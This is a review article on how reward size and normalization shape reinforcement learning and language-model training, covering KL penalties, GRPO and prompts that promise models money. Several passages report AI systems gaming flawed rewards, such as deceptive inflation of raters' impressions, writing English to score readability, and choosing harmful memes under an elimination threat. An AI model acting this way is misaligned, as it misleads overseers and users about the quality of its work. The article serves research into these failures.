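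Lowering the reward scale would not solve the problem, because with heavy-tailed rewards the average of exp(*r*/β) is infinite for every positive β, so the exponential formula no longer gives a best policy. Capping the reward does prevent the problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which limits how much a policy can gain from rare, extreme rewards.

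Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models would score unusually high. Using the best text they found for 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of 13. They did not search all possible text, so more extreme errors may exist.

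### Light-tailed errors can still cause a peak

The penalty works well when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to an answer's true quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening it in this case raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about normally distributed noise. If noise and quality have equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

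Yet Gao and colleagues did find a peak, even though reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because errors depend on quality. In their example, true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly right, but for answers within one point of average, its errors have a standard deviation of 2 and are equally often too high and too low.

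Average true quality is 0.56 among answers that the proxy rates above 0 and 0.74 among those it rates above 1, but only 0.34 among those it rates above 3. Excellent answers are so rare that most of the top scores go to mediocre answers that the proxy happens to overrate. As the threshold rises further, average quality slowly rises back towards 1, rather than returning to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. It would have no limit if the proxy's errors were independent of quality.

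The errors may come from features that the proxy has learned to reward. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues expect failures of this kind, outside the range of the training data, to be the main reason their gold scores fell.

### When a more accurate reward removes the peak

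*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared training with rewards from two different judges, using the same medical questions and rubrics. The weaker judge agreed with a panel of leading models on about 83% of criteria, and the stronger one on 92%. With the weaker judge, the trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of what it had gained. With the stronger judge, the score reached 0.316 at the end of training and was still rising. Each configuration had only one training run, but larger models trained with the weaker judge exploited its mistakes in much the same way.

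The better judge removed the peak in the rubric score, but the rubric was a flawed measure. The panel preferred the trained model to the original on 86% of questions when it compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and far less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to checking facts or avoiding faults.

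An imperfect reward can still be safe to optimize. In one of their proofs, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that scores each answer at its expected true quality, given the available comparisons. On average, a policy that optimizes this proxy gets exactly the true reward that the proxy predicts, so larger rewards cannot make the policy worse, however little data the proxy is based on. With few comparisons, the proxy gives most answers an average score.

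Ordinary reward models are often overconfident about unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts points from unfamiliar answers before choosing the best of *n*. Results then kept improving as *n* grew, instead of rising and then falling. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adjusts the reward model itself to avoid overrating such answers. Training with an ordinary reward model worked much better with a KL penalty, but training with the adjusted model worked better without one.

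A reward's usefulness depends on how far apart it scores the policy's answers, as well as on its accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that learning is slow if the answers all receive similar scores, even when the scores rank them correctly. A more accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one whose scores are further apart.

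A penalty can also be useful when the reward is accurate. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. In theory, a tiny β makes almost every answer correct while preserving the relative frequencies of the correct answers. But a network may be unable to represent that policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training then tends towards a policy that repeats a few correct answers, because this also earns nearly the full reward. Raising the reward scale would have the same effect as lowering β. The prediction is theoretical and doesn't include an estimate of how small β must be for this to happen.

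Developers disagree about whether to keep the penalty. *Translation with Thought* (2026) cites earlier findings that removing it can help models reason at length, but found that in translation, removing it made outputs much shorter and less informative. The best values of β were 0.001 and 0.005, and translations were slightly worse at 0.02 and above. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes training a trillion-parameter reasoning model and includes a test on another model without the penalty, which ended with the reward crashing. The probabilities that model assigned to its text during training had drifted from those it used when generating it. This was instability rather than overoptimization, in which the training reward would have kept rising.

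### Workers and policies with the same flawed measure

Overoptimization closely resembles the case of the worker who was paid only for quantity, and whose output lost value once the pay rate went too high. The worker's pride in quality counteracted the incentive, as the KL penalty counteracts the reward for a policy. In both cases, the outcome depends on how strong the reward is relative to whatever opposes it.

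But the worker cared about quality itself, whereas a KL penalty applies to any change from the starting policy, good or bad. An excellent answer that the starting policy would almost never have given receives the same penalty as equally unlikely nonsense. A strong penalty therefore also prevents improvements, which is why the true reward is lower at the top of the worked example's table than in the middle.

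A graph of true reward against reward scale also looks like the upside-down U in arousal theories, but nothing in the calculation corresponds to stress. Delaying a prize may help a student who chokes under pressure, but correcting a policy that has learned to exploit a flawed measure requires a better measure, a stronger penalty or less training. A better measure would also help the worker.

### Paying a cost to look good

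Human judgement can be a flawed measure because people don't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies systems that learn from raters who see only part of their work. Such training favours whatever looks best to the raters. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a policy that is best by this standard but not truly best must show "deceptive inflation", "overjustification" or both. Deceptive inflation means that the policy makes raters overrate its work more than the truly best policy would. Overjustification means that it makes raters underrate its work less than the truly best policy would, but does worse work as a result.

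Their everyday example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could report on the past week in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning. If the student instead uses the whole hour to describe every detail, the adviser gets a fuller picture of the work but has no time left to give advice.

In another example, a system installs software and a rater reads the log. A successful installation normally leaves no message, but the system can produce a long log that proves it did the work and that the user would rather not see. Suppose a silent installation is worth 10 points to the user, one with a long log is worth 8, and doing nothing is worth 0. A suspicious rater who sees an empty log thinks there is only a 10% chance that the system did the work, and so gives it 1 point. The long log gets 8 points, so the system learns to produce it, even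 though a silent installation is worth 2 points more to the user.

A more trusting rater would not solve the problem. A rater who is 90% sure that an empty log means success gives it 9 points, but doing nothing also leaves an empty log. In Lang and colleagues' version, installations sometimes fail and leave an error message, so doing nothing looks better than trying to install. In their simulation, the system learned to skip the installation when the rater was this trusting.

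With a KL penalty, multiplying the rater's scores by ten would make the system choose the highest-scoring action more consistently, even though it would not change which action that is. The same is true of any other flawed reward.

Lang and colleagues chose the word "overjustification" as "a nod to" the effect in psychology, but the two phenomena have little else in common. The system has no earlier interest to lose, and it produces the long log because the rater gave such logs higher scores.

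One possible remedy is to account for what the rater could see when inferring the reward from the ratings. In four simulated cases where ordinary training chose the wrong action, this correction led to the right one in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information to identify the right reward, so the system kept hiding its error messages.

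## When training makes a system insensitive to reward size

A designer may give two results different rewards and find that the difference does not affect what the system learns. Some people call this "learned indifference", but the phrase has no settled meaning in reinforcement learning and could refer to several unrelated problems. In some, the training program discards the size of a reward before the system can learn from it. In others, a large reward masks the effect of a small one.

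AI safety researchers use "indifference" for a property they deliberately design into an agent. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes ways to change an agent's rewards so that it has no reason to influence a particular event, such as its own shutdown. In the paper's example, a robot hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. To earn more at the bar, the robot gives everyone a wristband, including teenagers. One remedy is to base the bar reward on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had always checked ID, so that giving one to a teenager earns the robot nothing.

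The robot still responds to every other difference in reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that deleting every reward from an agent's plans would reliably make it indifferent, but would also disconnect it from its goal. The problems below are accidental, and the designer usually wants to restore the lost difference.

### Rewards cut to a fixed range

In 2015, DeepMind published DQN, a system that learned to play many Atari video games using the same settings for each. Because the games award very different numbers of points, DeepMind kept training stable by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet worth 25 points and a ghost worth 1,600 therefore both counted as 1.

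A system trained this way learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size. Suppose that catching a ghost worth 1,600 points takes as long as eating three pellets worth 75 points in total. After clipping, the pellets yield three times as much reward as the ghost.

In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) restored sensitivity to reward size with a method called PopArt. It keeps a running average and spread of the total rewards the network has to predict. The network predicts how many spreads each total lies above or below the average. When the average or spread changes, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in points stay the same. If the average is 50 and the spread is 10, an output of 0.2 means 52 points. If large rewards then raise the average to 150 and the spread to 100, the output becomes −0.98, which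 still means 52.

The researchers trained a later version of DQN on 57 games with PopArt instead of clipping. In Ms. Pac-Man, it learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher than the clipped system. It did at least as well as the clipped system in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, the average gain was 34 points and the median gain was 0.4. Large improvements in a few games therefore account for most of the average.

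Scores in some games were much lower with PopArt than with clipping. In Time Pilot, the system with PopArt learned to shoot a valuable mothership quickly, which moved it to the next level. The clipped system shot at anything that moved and scored more points. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to short-sightedness, since both systems gave little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. *Return-based Scaling* also found that clipping produced the highest average score among the methods it compared, and suggests that counting rewards regardless of size happens to suit many Atari games. This may not hold outside Atari.

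Later Atari systems mostly use a compromise. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how they compress the reward totals the network predicts, which reduces the difference between large and small totals without removing it. With a plain square root, for instance, a total of 1,600 would count 8 times as much as a total of 25, instead of 64 times.

A system trained on clipped rewards never develops a preference for ghosts, because the training program removes the difference in reward size before the system can learn it. Its indifference looks a little like crowding out, but crowding out weakens a preference that already exists.

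### Rewards compared within a group

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, also removes information about reward size. It calculates each answer's advantage as

(*r* − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation come from the rewards for a group of answers to the same question. Multiplying all rewards by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of 0, 100 and 200.

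Relative sizes within the group still matter. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 give advantages of −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41, so training now discourages the middle answer. But *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers per question, only the sign of the difference between their rewards matters. The better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. A bigger prize therefore has no effect, unlike in the workplace tournaments described earlier.

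If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group teaches nothing. When rewards are simply 1 for right and 0 for wrong, this happens with probability

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

where *p* is the chance of a right answer and *G* is the number of answers. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get eight out of eight, and learn nothing, in about 66% of groups.

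Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter language model on 215,608 mathematics problems. They calculated that 44% of groups would give the model nothing to learn from with eight answers per problem, and 17% with 64. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) found that 69% of the recorded groups were useless in this way in an actual training run with four answers per problem. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports 85% at the worst point of training, and notes that a larger reward for correct answers would not help because the rewards within each of these groups would still be equal.

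*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models performed worse when more of their groups contained only wrong answers, with a correlation of −0.86. A weak model will produce more of these groups anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that losing the updates from those groups caused the poor performance.

The DAPO method discards groups in which all answers get the same reward and generates new ones. This worked well in a small simulation by Bay and Yearick, but required 3.5 times as many answers. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* proposes giving every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the rest of the group. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers adding artificial wrong answers to groups where every answer is correct. Adding one to a group of eight gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight raises this to 0.97.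 But the paper warns that a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance.

When all eight attempts at a problem in a GRPO group fail, the group doesn't change the policy. A person who fails eight times in a row may lose heart and stop trying, but the policy gets no worse at the problem. It also doesn't improve unless it learns something useful from other questions.

### Arguments about dividing by the spread

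In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticised GRPO for giving too much weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards enlarges their advantages. They also objected that GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer is penalised less per word than a short one. The model can therefore drift towards longer wrong answers. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions.

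*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to these methods, claims that GRPO gives the most weight to questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. This is true for a single unusual answer, but it is misleading for the question as a whole. Bay and Yearick proved that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from a question is the difference between the average gradients of its right and wrong answers, multiplied by the spread of the rewards, which is small for these questions. Without GRPO's division by the spread, the multiplier is the square of the spread.

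| Correct answers out of eight | Multiplier with the division | Multiplier without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An evenly split group has the largest multiplier with or without the division, but the division narrows the gap between it and the lopsided groups. On the set of mathematics problems, with very large groups, very easy and very hard problems would contribute 24.7% of the total update with the division and 13.9% without it. In the simulation, which used groups of eight, they contributed 17.0% with the division and 14.3% without it.

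The extra weight on hard problems may be useful. In the simulation, the success rate on the hardest quarter of problems reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. But each simulated problem had its own parameter, so learning one problem could not interfere with learning another, as it can in a real network. The division also lengthens every step, which may explain some of the advantage.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that if one answer in eight is right by chance, GRPO still gives it a large advantage. With graded rewards, dividing by the spread of rewards for a single question can turn a trivial difference between answers into a large update. According to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), dividing by the spread of rewards across a whole batch of questions avoids this, because a tiny difference then stays tiny relative to the other differences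 in the batch. Multiplying every reward by 100 would still not change the updates.

### When one part of a reward drowns out another

Developers often want several things from an answer, so they reward each one separately and add up the rewards. Suppose each of four answers gets 1 point if it is correct and up to 10 points for style. The table compares three ways of calculating their advantages.

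| Answer | Correctness | Style | Normalize the sum | Normalize each part, then add | Count style only if correct, then normalize the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1.41 | −0.4 | +0.30 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 0 | +0.8 | +1.51 |
| C | 0 | 9 | +1.41 | +0.4 | −0.90 |
| D | 0 | 6 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.90 |

Normalizing the sum reinforces a wrong answer most, because style scores vary five times as much as correctness scores. Correctness would have to be worth more than 7 points for both correct answers to get positive advantages this way. Normalizing each part before adding them gives style and correctness equal influence, and B, which is correct and reasonably well written, gets the highest advantage. But the wrong answer C still gets a positive advantage, and the correct answer A gets a negative one. The last column puts correctness first instead of giving the two equal influence.

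In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved that if the parts of a reward are uncorrelated, those with more variance have more influence on GRPO's advantages. They then trained language models to translate English into accurate, readable Japanese. A Llama model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing simple English sentences instead, which scored 0.99 for readability.

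Training the model to translate into Chinese had a similar result. Before training, 14.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese. GRPO raised this to 68.7% and Dr. GRPO to 70.7%, while MO-GRPO, which normalizes each part of the reward before adding them, reduced it to 5.6%. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the spread, so the division cannot be what lets one part of a reward dominate. The cause is adding parts that vary by different amounts.

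Ichihara and colleagues also added a heavy penalty to the readability score for text that wasn't Chinese. The share of such text then fell to about 1% for all three methods, and a language-model judge preferred the GRPO translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Most of the harm had therefore come from a readability measure that the model could satisfy without translating. Normalizing each part of the reward made this flaw harder to exploit but didn't remove it.

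Giving rewards equal influence can also prevent learning. In another experiment, one reward favoured good answers and tended to favour long ones, while a second favoured answers of a certain length. Training with MO-GRPO barely changed either score. The researchers consider this the right result when two rewards conflict, but a developer who cared mainly about quality would have wasted the training run. They acknowledge that equal weights are a poor choice when one goal, such as safety, matters more than another, such as style.

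Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed nearly the same method, with a further normalization across the batch. They were concerned that GRPO gives different combinations of rewards the same advantage. For example, if one of two answers meets neither of two requirements, the other gets the same advantage whether it meets one or both. They tested their method on the tool-calling task from *ToolRL*, which rewards both correct calls and the right format. The table gives averages over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

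| Training | Accuracy | Answers in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the spread | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model learned to call tools but never learned the format, possibly because of how the division treats groups in which all the tool calls score the same. In those groups, it enlarges the remaining differences in format, which would otherwise be small compared with the differences in other groups. If so, the same step that exaggerates trivial differences can also help a model learn from a useful reward that would otherwise have little effect.

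### Changing a weight without changing the result

An obvious remedy for a dominant reward is to reduce its weight. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model that received 1 point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 1 for keeping its response within 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and the effect became clear only at 0.25.

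GRPO's arithmetic explains part of this. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) considers a model that receives a small penalty for each unnecessary use of a tool for examining images. If every answer in a group is correct, dividing by the spread of the rewards cancels the penalty's size, so a penalty of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.5. The paper fixes this by normalizing the correctness reward but only subtracting the average from the penalty, without dividing by the spread. In the length experiment, the weight on length likewise cancels whenever all the answers in a group are equally correct.

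This can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO applies the weights after dividing each part of the reward by its spread, and changing the weights had just as little effect. Liu, Dong and colleagues think the main reason is that keeping a response short is much easier than solving the problem, so the model learns to do that first at almost any weight.

With GDPO, giving the length reward only to correct answers raised accuracy on problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, the model solved 55.4% of the problems, and 85.6% of its responses were over the limit. The original length reward therefore made the model less accurate, and the conditional one avoided this loss while still shortening most responses.

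For essays or advice, no clear line separates correct answers from wrong ones, and a small reward for brevity can overturn judgements of quality. Suppose four answers score 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76 for quality, and the first two get a bonus of 0.05 for being short. The bonus raises the average from 0.73 to 0.755. The third answer, still at 0.74, is now below average, while the second has risen from below average to above it, at 0.77. Training now discourages the third answer and encourages the second, even though the third is better.

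In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) applied an existing method of rewarding brevity to stored answers and counted how many advantages changed sign. With graded quality scores, 11.73% did, but only 0.30% did when they converted the same scores to 0 or 1, because the reward for brevity can seldom outweigh a full-point gap in quality.

They then retrained a model with that method, but set any advantage that had changed sign to zero. Both versions wrote responses about a third shorter than a model trained for quality alone. The original version kept about 75% of that model's quality gain, and the corrected version kept 87%. Their own method gives a bonus only to shorter answers that already have positive advantages, so it can never change a sign. It kept 102% of the gain, but only 82% when the bonus had a fixed strength. The bonus therefore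 has to preserve the signs and also shrink when the good answers differ clearly in quality.

### Exploration bonuses that stop mattering

A large task reward can outweigh an exploration bonus. Suppose a system predicts that a familiar action will earn 1 point and an untried one 0.95, and the bonus for trying something new is 0.1. The untried action scores higher, 1.05 to 1. If the engineer multiplies the task rewards by ten but leaves the bonus unchanged, the familiar action scores higher, 10 to 9.6. The untried action might be worth 20, but the system may never try it and learn this. Multiplying the bonus by ten as well would keep the untried action ahead.

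With GRPO, the same bonus can have almost no effect on one question and dominate the next. Suppose one answer in a group of eight earns an extra 0.01 for being unusual. If four of the eight are correct, the bonus raises that answer's advantage by less than 0.02. If all eight are wrong, the bonus alone determines every answer's advantage. The small prediction reward took over in a similar way in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*.

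A bonus can also cancel out completely. If a developer rewards two answers for differing from each other, both receive the same bonus, and subtracting the average removes it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* shows that when GRPO uses two answers per question, no reward of this kind affects training, however large it is.

The closest parallel in training to crowding out occurs when a large reward for results outweighs an exploration bonus and appears to extinguish the system's curiosity. The bonus is still there, however, and will guide the system again if the engineer removes the task reward, although a policy that has almost stopped trying new things may recover slowly. In Deci's experiments, by contrast, people's interest was lower after the payment had stopped. The Haifa results also differ, because a tiny payment lowered performance and a larger one raised it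 above the unpaid level, whereas an exploration bonus matters less and less as the task reward grows.

### Large penalties and doing nothing

Penalties can teach a system to stop acting. Suppose that an attempt earns *R* if it succeeds and loses *L* if it fails, while doing nothing earns 0. Trying is worthwhile on average only if the chance of success is above

*L* / (*R* + *L*)

With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 1 for failure, attempting a task is better than doing nothing only if the success rate is above 50%. With a penalty of 10, that threshold rises to 91%. A beginner who succeeds 30% of the time does better by doing nothing, even if practice would have raised the success rate to 95%, where each attempt earns 0.45 on average. Multiplying both the reward and the penalty by ten doesn't change the threshold, so the danger comes from a penalty that is large relative to the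 reward.

GRPO can make this passivity permanent. Once the policy does nothing in every attempt in a group, all the rewards are equal, so there is no update.

*Optimal Planning of Hybrid Energy Storage Systems using Curtailed Renewable Energy* (2022) describes a system that learned to charge and discharge batteries, with a penalty for exceeding their limits. As the penalty grew, violations became steadily rarer. Profits rose at first because the penalty prevented costly mistakes, then fell as the system became too cautious and avoided useful actions as well. This is another upside-down U that doesn't require stress.

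Making the penalty small can also cause problems. In *Imagined Potential Games* (2024), simulated agents had to pass through a hallway without colliding. When the collision penalty was very high, they kept so far from the walls that they never entered the hallway, but when it was very low, they could crash on purpose to end the smaller losses that accumulated as they moved. They also stayed still if the reward for approaching the goal was less than the penalty for the energy used.

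In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot earned its main reward for being at a target when time ran out. It lost points throughout, and lost more while walking, so it learned to save effort by waiting until the last moment and then running. The researchers added a small penalty for waiting far from the target. They also rewarded any movement in the right direction early in training, then removed this reward so that it would not affect the final behaviour.

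Without any reward for success, a penalty leaves a system no reason to act. *RLVP* (2026) reports that training with a penalty alone reduced task success to zero in every run. Because those runs had no reward, they can't show how large a penalty must be to overwhelm one. The paper recommends keeping the outcome reward as the main signal, and rewarding right actions as well as penalizing wrong ones. Penalties cause passivity only if a system can avoid them by doing nothing. The simulated network defenders described earlier lost points when an attacker succeeded, so they couldn't protect their scores by staying idle, and multiplying all their penalties by ten did no detectable harm.

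Some engineers deliberately make losses count for less to keep a system from becoming passive. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) describes systems trained to explore three-dimensional mazes and similar worlds. The training program squashed rewards to between −1 and 1, then multiplied gains by 5 and losses by 0.3. With the largest possible gain and loss, trying is worthwhile once the chance of success exceeds about 6%. But the squashing makes a loss of 10 almost identical to a loss of 1,000, so the system becomes insensitive to how bad a failure is.

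People also hold back when failure carries a heavy penalty. A surgeon who faces severe punishment for any death might refuse the sickest patients. That is a sensible response to a badly chosen penalty, and a system that has learned to do nothing may be responding to its penalties in the same way. The Haifa students who answered no questions were in a different position, since nobody penalised them for wrong answers and trying could only have earned them more.

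The surgeon can start operating again as soon as the hospital changes its rules. But a policy that has stopped acting gets no evidence that a penalty has shrunk, because it no longer does anything that would incur one. The engineer has to get it to act again, for example with a temporary reward like the one for the legged robot.

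## What language models do when promised a reward

A promise in a prompt comes before the attempt, as the offers of money did in India and at MIT, whereas a training update comes after it. Language models learn from human writing, including accounts of how people react to money and threats, so they might react similarly. But the offers made to models are hypothetical, because nobody pays the model and it has nothing to buy.

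### Fifty cents for a correct answer

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort. One is close to the MIT adding task, with 16 numbers in each grid instead of 12. Others included counting zeros in a table and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Each model tried each task 20 times with each of five prompts. With the one prompt that didn't mention pay, 68.5% of answers were correct. The table shows the results for the other four.

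| | No pay | $0.50 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Prompt telling the model it is a human participant | 68.6% | 68.6% |

With the ordinary prompt, the offer probably changes performance by somewhere between a loss of one percentage point and a gain of two, based on the reported standard errors. Some of the paper's p-values are above 1, which is impossible, but the estimates agree with the averages in the table.

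Most changes for a single model on a single task were no more than two answers in 20, which chance easily produces, and they had no consistent direction. There is therefore little sign that the steady average hides some models improving and others getting worse, as it can with people. Models already solved 97.6% of the number grids without an offer, so money could hardly have improved their scores on that task. Scores had plenty of room to fall, but across the eight tasks they didn't fall.

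Belotti and colleagues argue that models have no effort to adjust, because each prompt sets off a fixed computation. This is roughly true of each token a model generates, but many models can also write a longer or shorter chain of reasoning before they answer. The experiment limited this by marking a response wrong if the reasoning and answer together exceeded 2,048 tokens. The result is therefore good evidence that a small offer doesn't change accuracy on short problems, but weaker evidence about long projects, where the amount of work a model does can vary more.

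### A thousand dollars for one of two tasks

Money has a clearer effect when a model can choose between tasks. For *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,305 tasks, from explaining computer code to counting to a billion, and gave them to five models, all older than those in *Artificial Effort*. In one experiment, each model chose between two tasks, one of which came with an extra sentence. The sentence promised $1,000 for success, threatened punishment, or said that the task was probably too difficult and that effort would make no difference. Without the extra sentence, models picked each task about half the time.

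| Share choosing the task with the extra sentence | $1,000 reward | Punishment | Effort is pointless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 43% | 25% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 84% | 76% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | 63% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 88% | 79% | 1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 95% | 50% | 21% |
| Average | 81% | 62% | 13% |

The models never had to do the tasks they chose, because the researchers stopped each one before it started work. Oddly, a threat of punishment made three of the models more likely to choose a task. They may have taken the threat as a demand to do it.

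In a separate experiment, the models did the tasks and GPT-4o graded their answers for qualities such as completeness and attention to detail. Promising $1,000 raised the models' reported motivation, as did the other encouraging prompts, but answers improved only for some combinations of model and prompt. In every model except Llama, threatening a loss of money improved performance more than promising a gain. Thinking of a prize as a possible loss also helped people in the experiment by Dunne, Chib and colleagues. There it reduced choking, whereas the models showed no general decline in performance.

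Telling models that their effort was pointless made all five write shorter and worse answers. This could be discouragement, or the models, which are trained to follow instructions, may have taken the prompt's statement that there was "no point in trying hard" as a request to do less.

Models also tended to do better on tasks for which they reported more motivation, with a correlation of 0.33. Nahum and colleagues consider this similar to the link between motivation and performance in people. But 169 of the tasks required physical actions, which a language model can't perform, and models often gave inability to do the task as the reason for low motivation. Part of the correlation may therefore just reflect which tasks the models could do.

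### A bonus for breaking the rules

An offer of money can also make a model less likely to do what the money rewards. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) contains business dilemmas in which an employee could follow a company rule, break it to serve a wider business goal, or refer the decision to a superior. In one, a major client threatens to leave unless the company adds a custom feature that its rules forbid.

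People with work experience chose to break the rule in 10.9% of cases, and in 20.1% when breaking it would also bring the employee a bonus, a promotion or some other personal benefit. With the same benefit on offer, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke the rule in only 0.6% to 4.0% of cases. Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 usually broke it when there was no personal benefit, but did so less often when there was one.

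The bonus was imaginary for the people too, so that can't explain the difference. Kawarada and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to avoid self-serving behaviour. The offer seems to work here as information, much as a bonus does in Bénabou and Tirole's theory. The reader learns from it that the employee has a conflict of interest, which is a reason to be more careful about breaking the rule.

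### Praise, scrutiny and stress

In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) used praise instead of pay, giving the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss mathematics problems with prompts that praised either caution or confident, concise answers. When the model reasoned at length, it solved 19 of 24 problems with praise for caution and 16 of 24 with praise for confidence. The three-problem difference could easily be due to chance. At a medium reasoning setting, the model solved 15 with either kind of praise.

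Praise for caution made the model's hidden reasoning about 550 characters longer. If the length of reasoning is a fair measure of effort, wording can change a model's effort without clearly changing its accuracy, as the huge bonus did for most of the problems in Nairobi.

In another test, Ahmed and colleagues told the model that someone would review its reasoning. It wrote over a thousand more characters than it did without a reviewer. It solved one fewer of the 24 problems at the medium setting and two more at the high setting. Having an audience lowered the Chicago students' anagram scores by about 40%, but the model's scores didn't fall nearly that much. However, the prompt without a reviewer also asked for the shortest possible answer, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of being reviewed.

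*StressPrompt* (2024) claims that stress affects language models' performance in the way the Yerkes-Dodson law describes. It reports that models followed instructions, reasoned and handled emotional questions best when prompts were moderately stressful, and that high stress made them worse at tasks such as detecting bias. It uses the simplified version of the law, which ignores task difficulty, so a proper test in models would also have to vary difficulty.

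A best score at a moderate stress level is weak evidence on its own. If stress had no effect and a researcher tested ten levels, the best score would still fall at one of the eight levels between the extremes 80% of the time by chance. Making a prompt more stressful also requires changing its wording, and some wordings are clearer instructions. The evidence would be stronger if a new set of prompts produced the same rise and fall. Even then, the curve would be about stress rather than reward, since a stressful prompt need not offer a reward.

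None of these experiments varied the amount of money, so their results neither support nor rule out the idea that performance rises and then falls as the promised reward grows. Belotti and colleagues offered only 50 cents and Nahum and colleagues only $1,000. Comparing the two studies would not help, because they used different models, tasks and scoring. An experiment would need to test at least three amounts on the same tasks to show this pattern.

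### The threat of elimination

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models play investors who earned points, called karma, by choosing memes to post on simulated internet forums. Some of the memes were harmful, for example because they dehumanised a group of people. In the high-pressure version, models had to reach a karma target to stay in the simulation, and they chose harmful memes 14.8 percentage points more often on average (95% interval 10.4 to 19.3). The share of harmful choices rose for all ten models.

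Several things had changed at once, so the researchers varied them separately with three of the models.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on harmful choices, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to pursue karma aggressively | −2.0 | −12.2 to +8.2 |
| Threatening language alone | −3.0 | −10.1 to +3.0 |
| Doubling the target, without elimination | −1.0 | −10.2 to +8.2 |
| Adding elimination for missing the target, in calm language | +9.2 | +1.0 to +17.3 |
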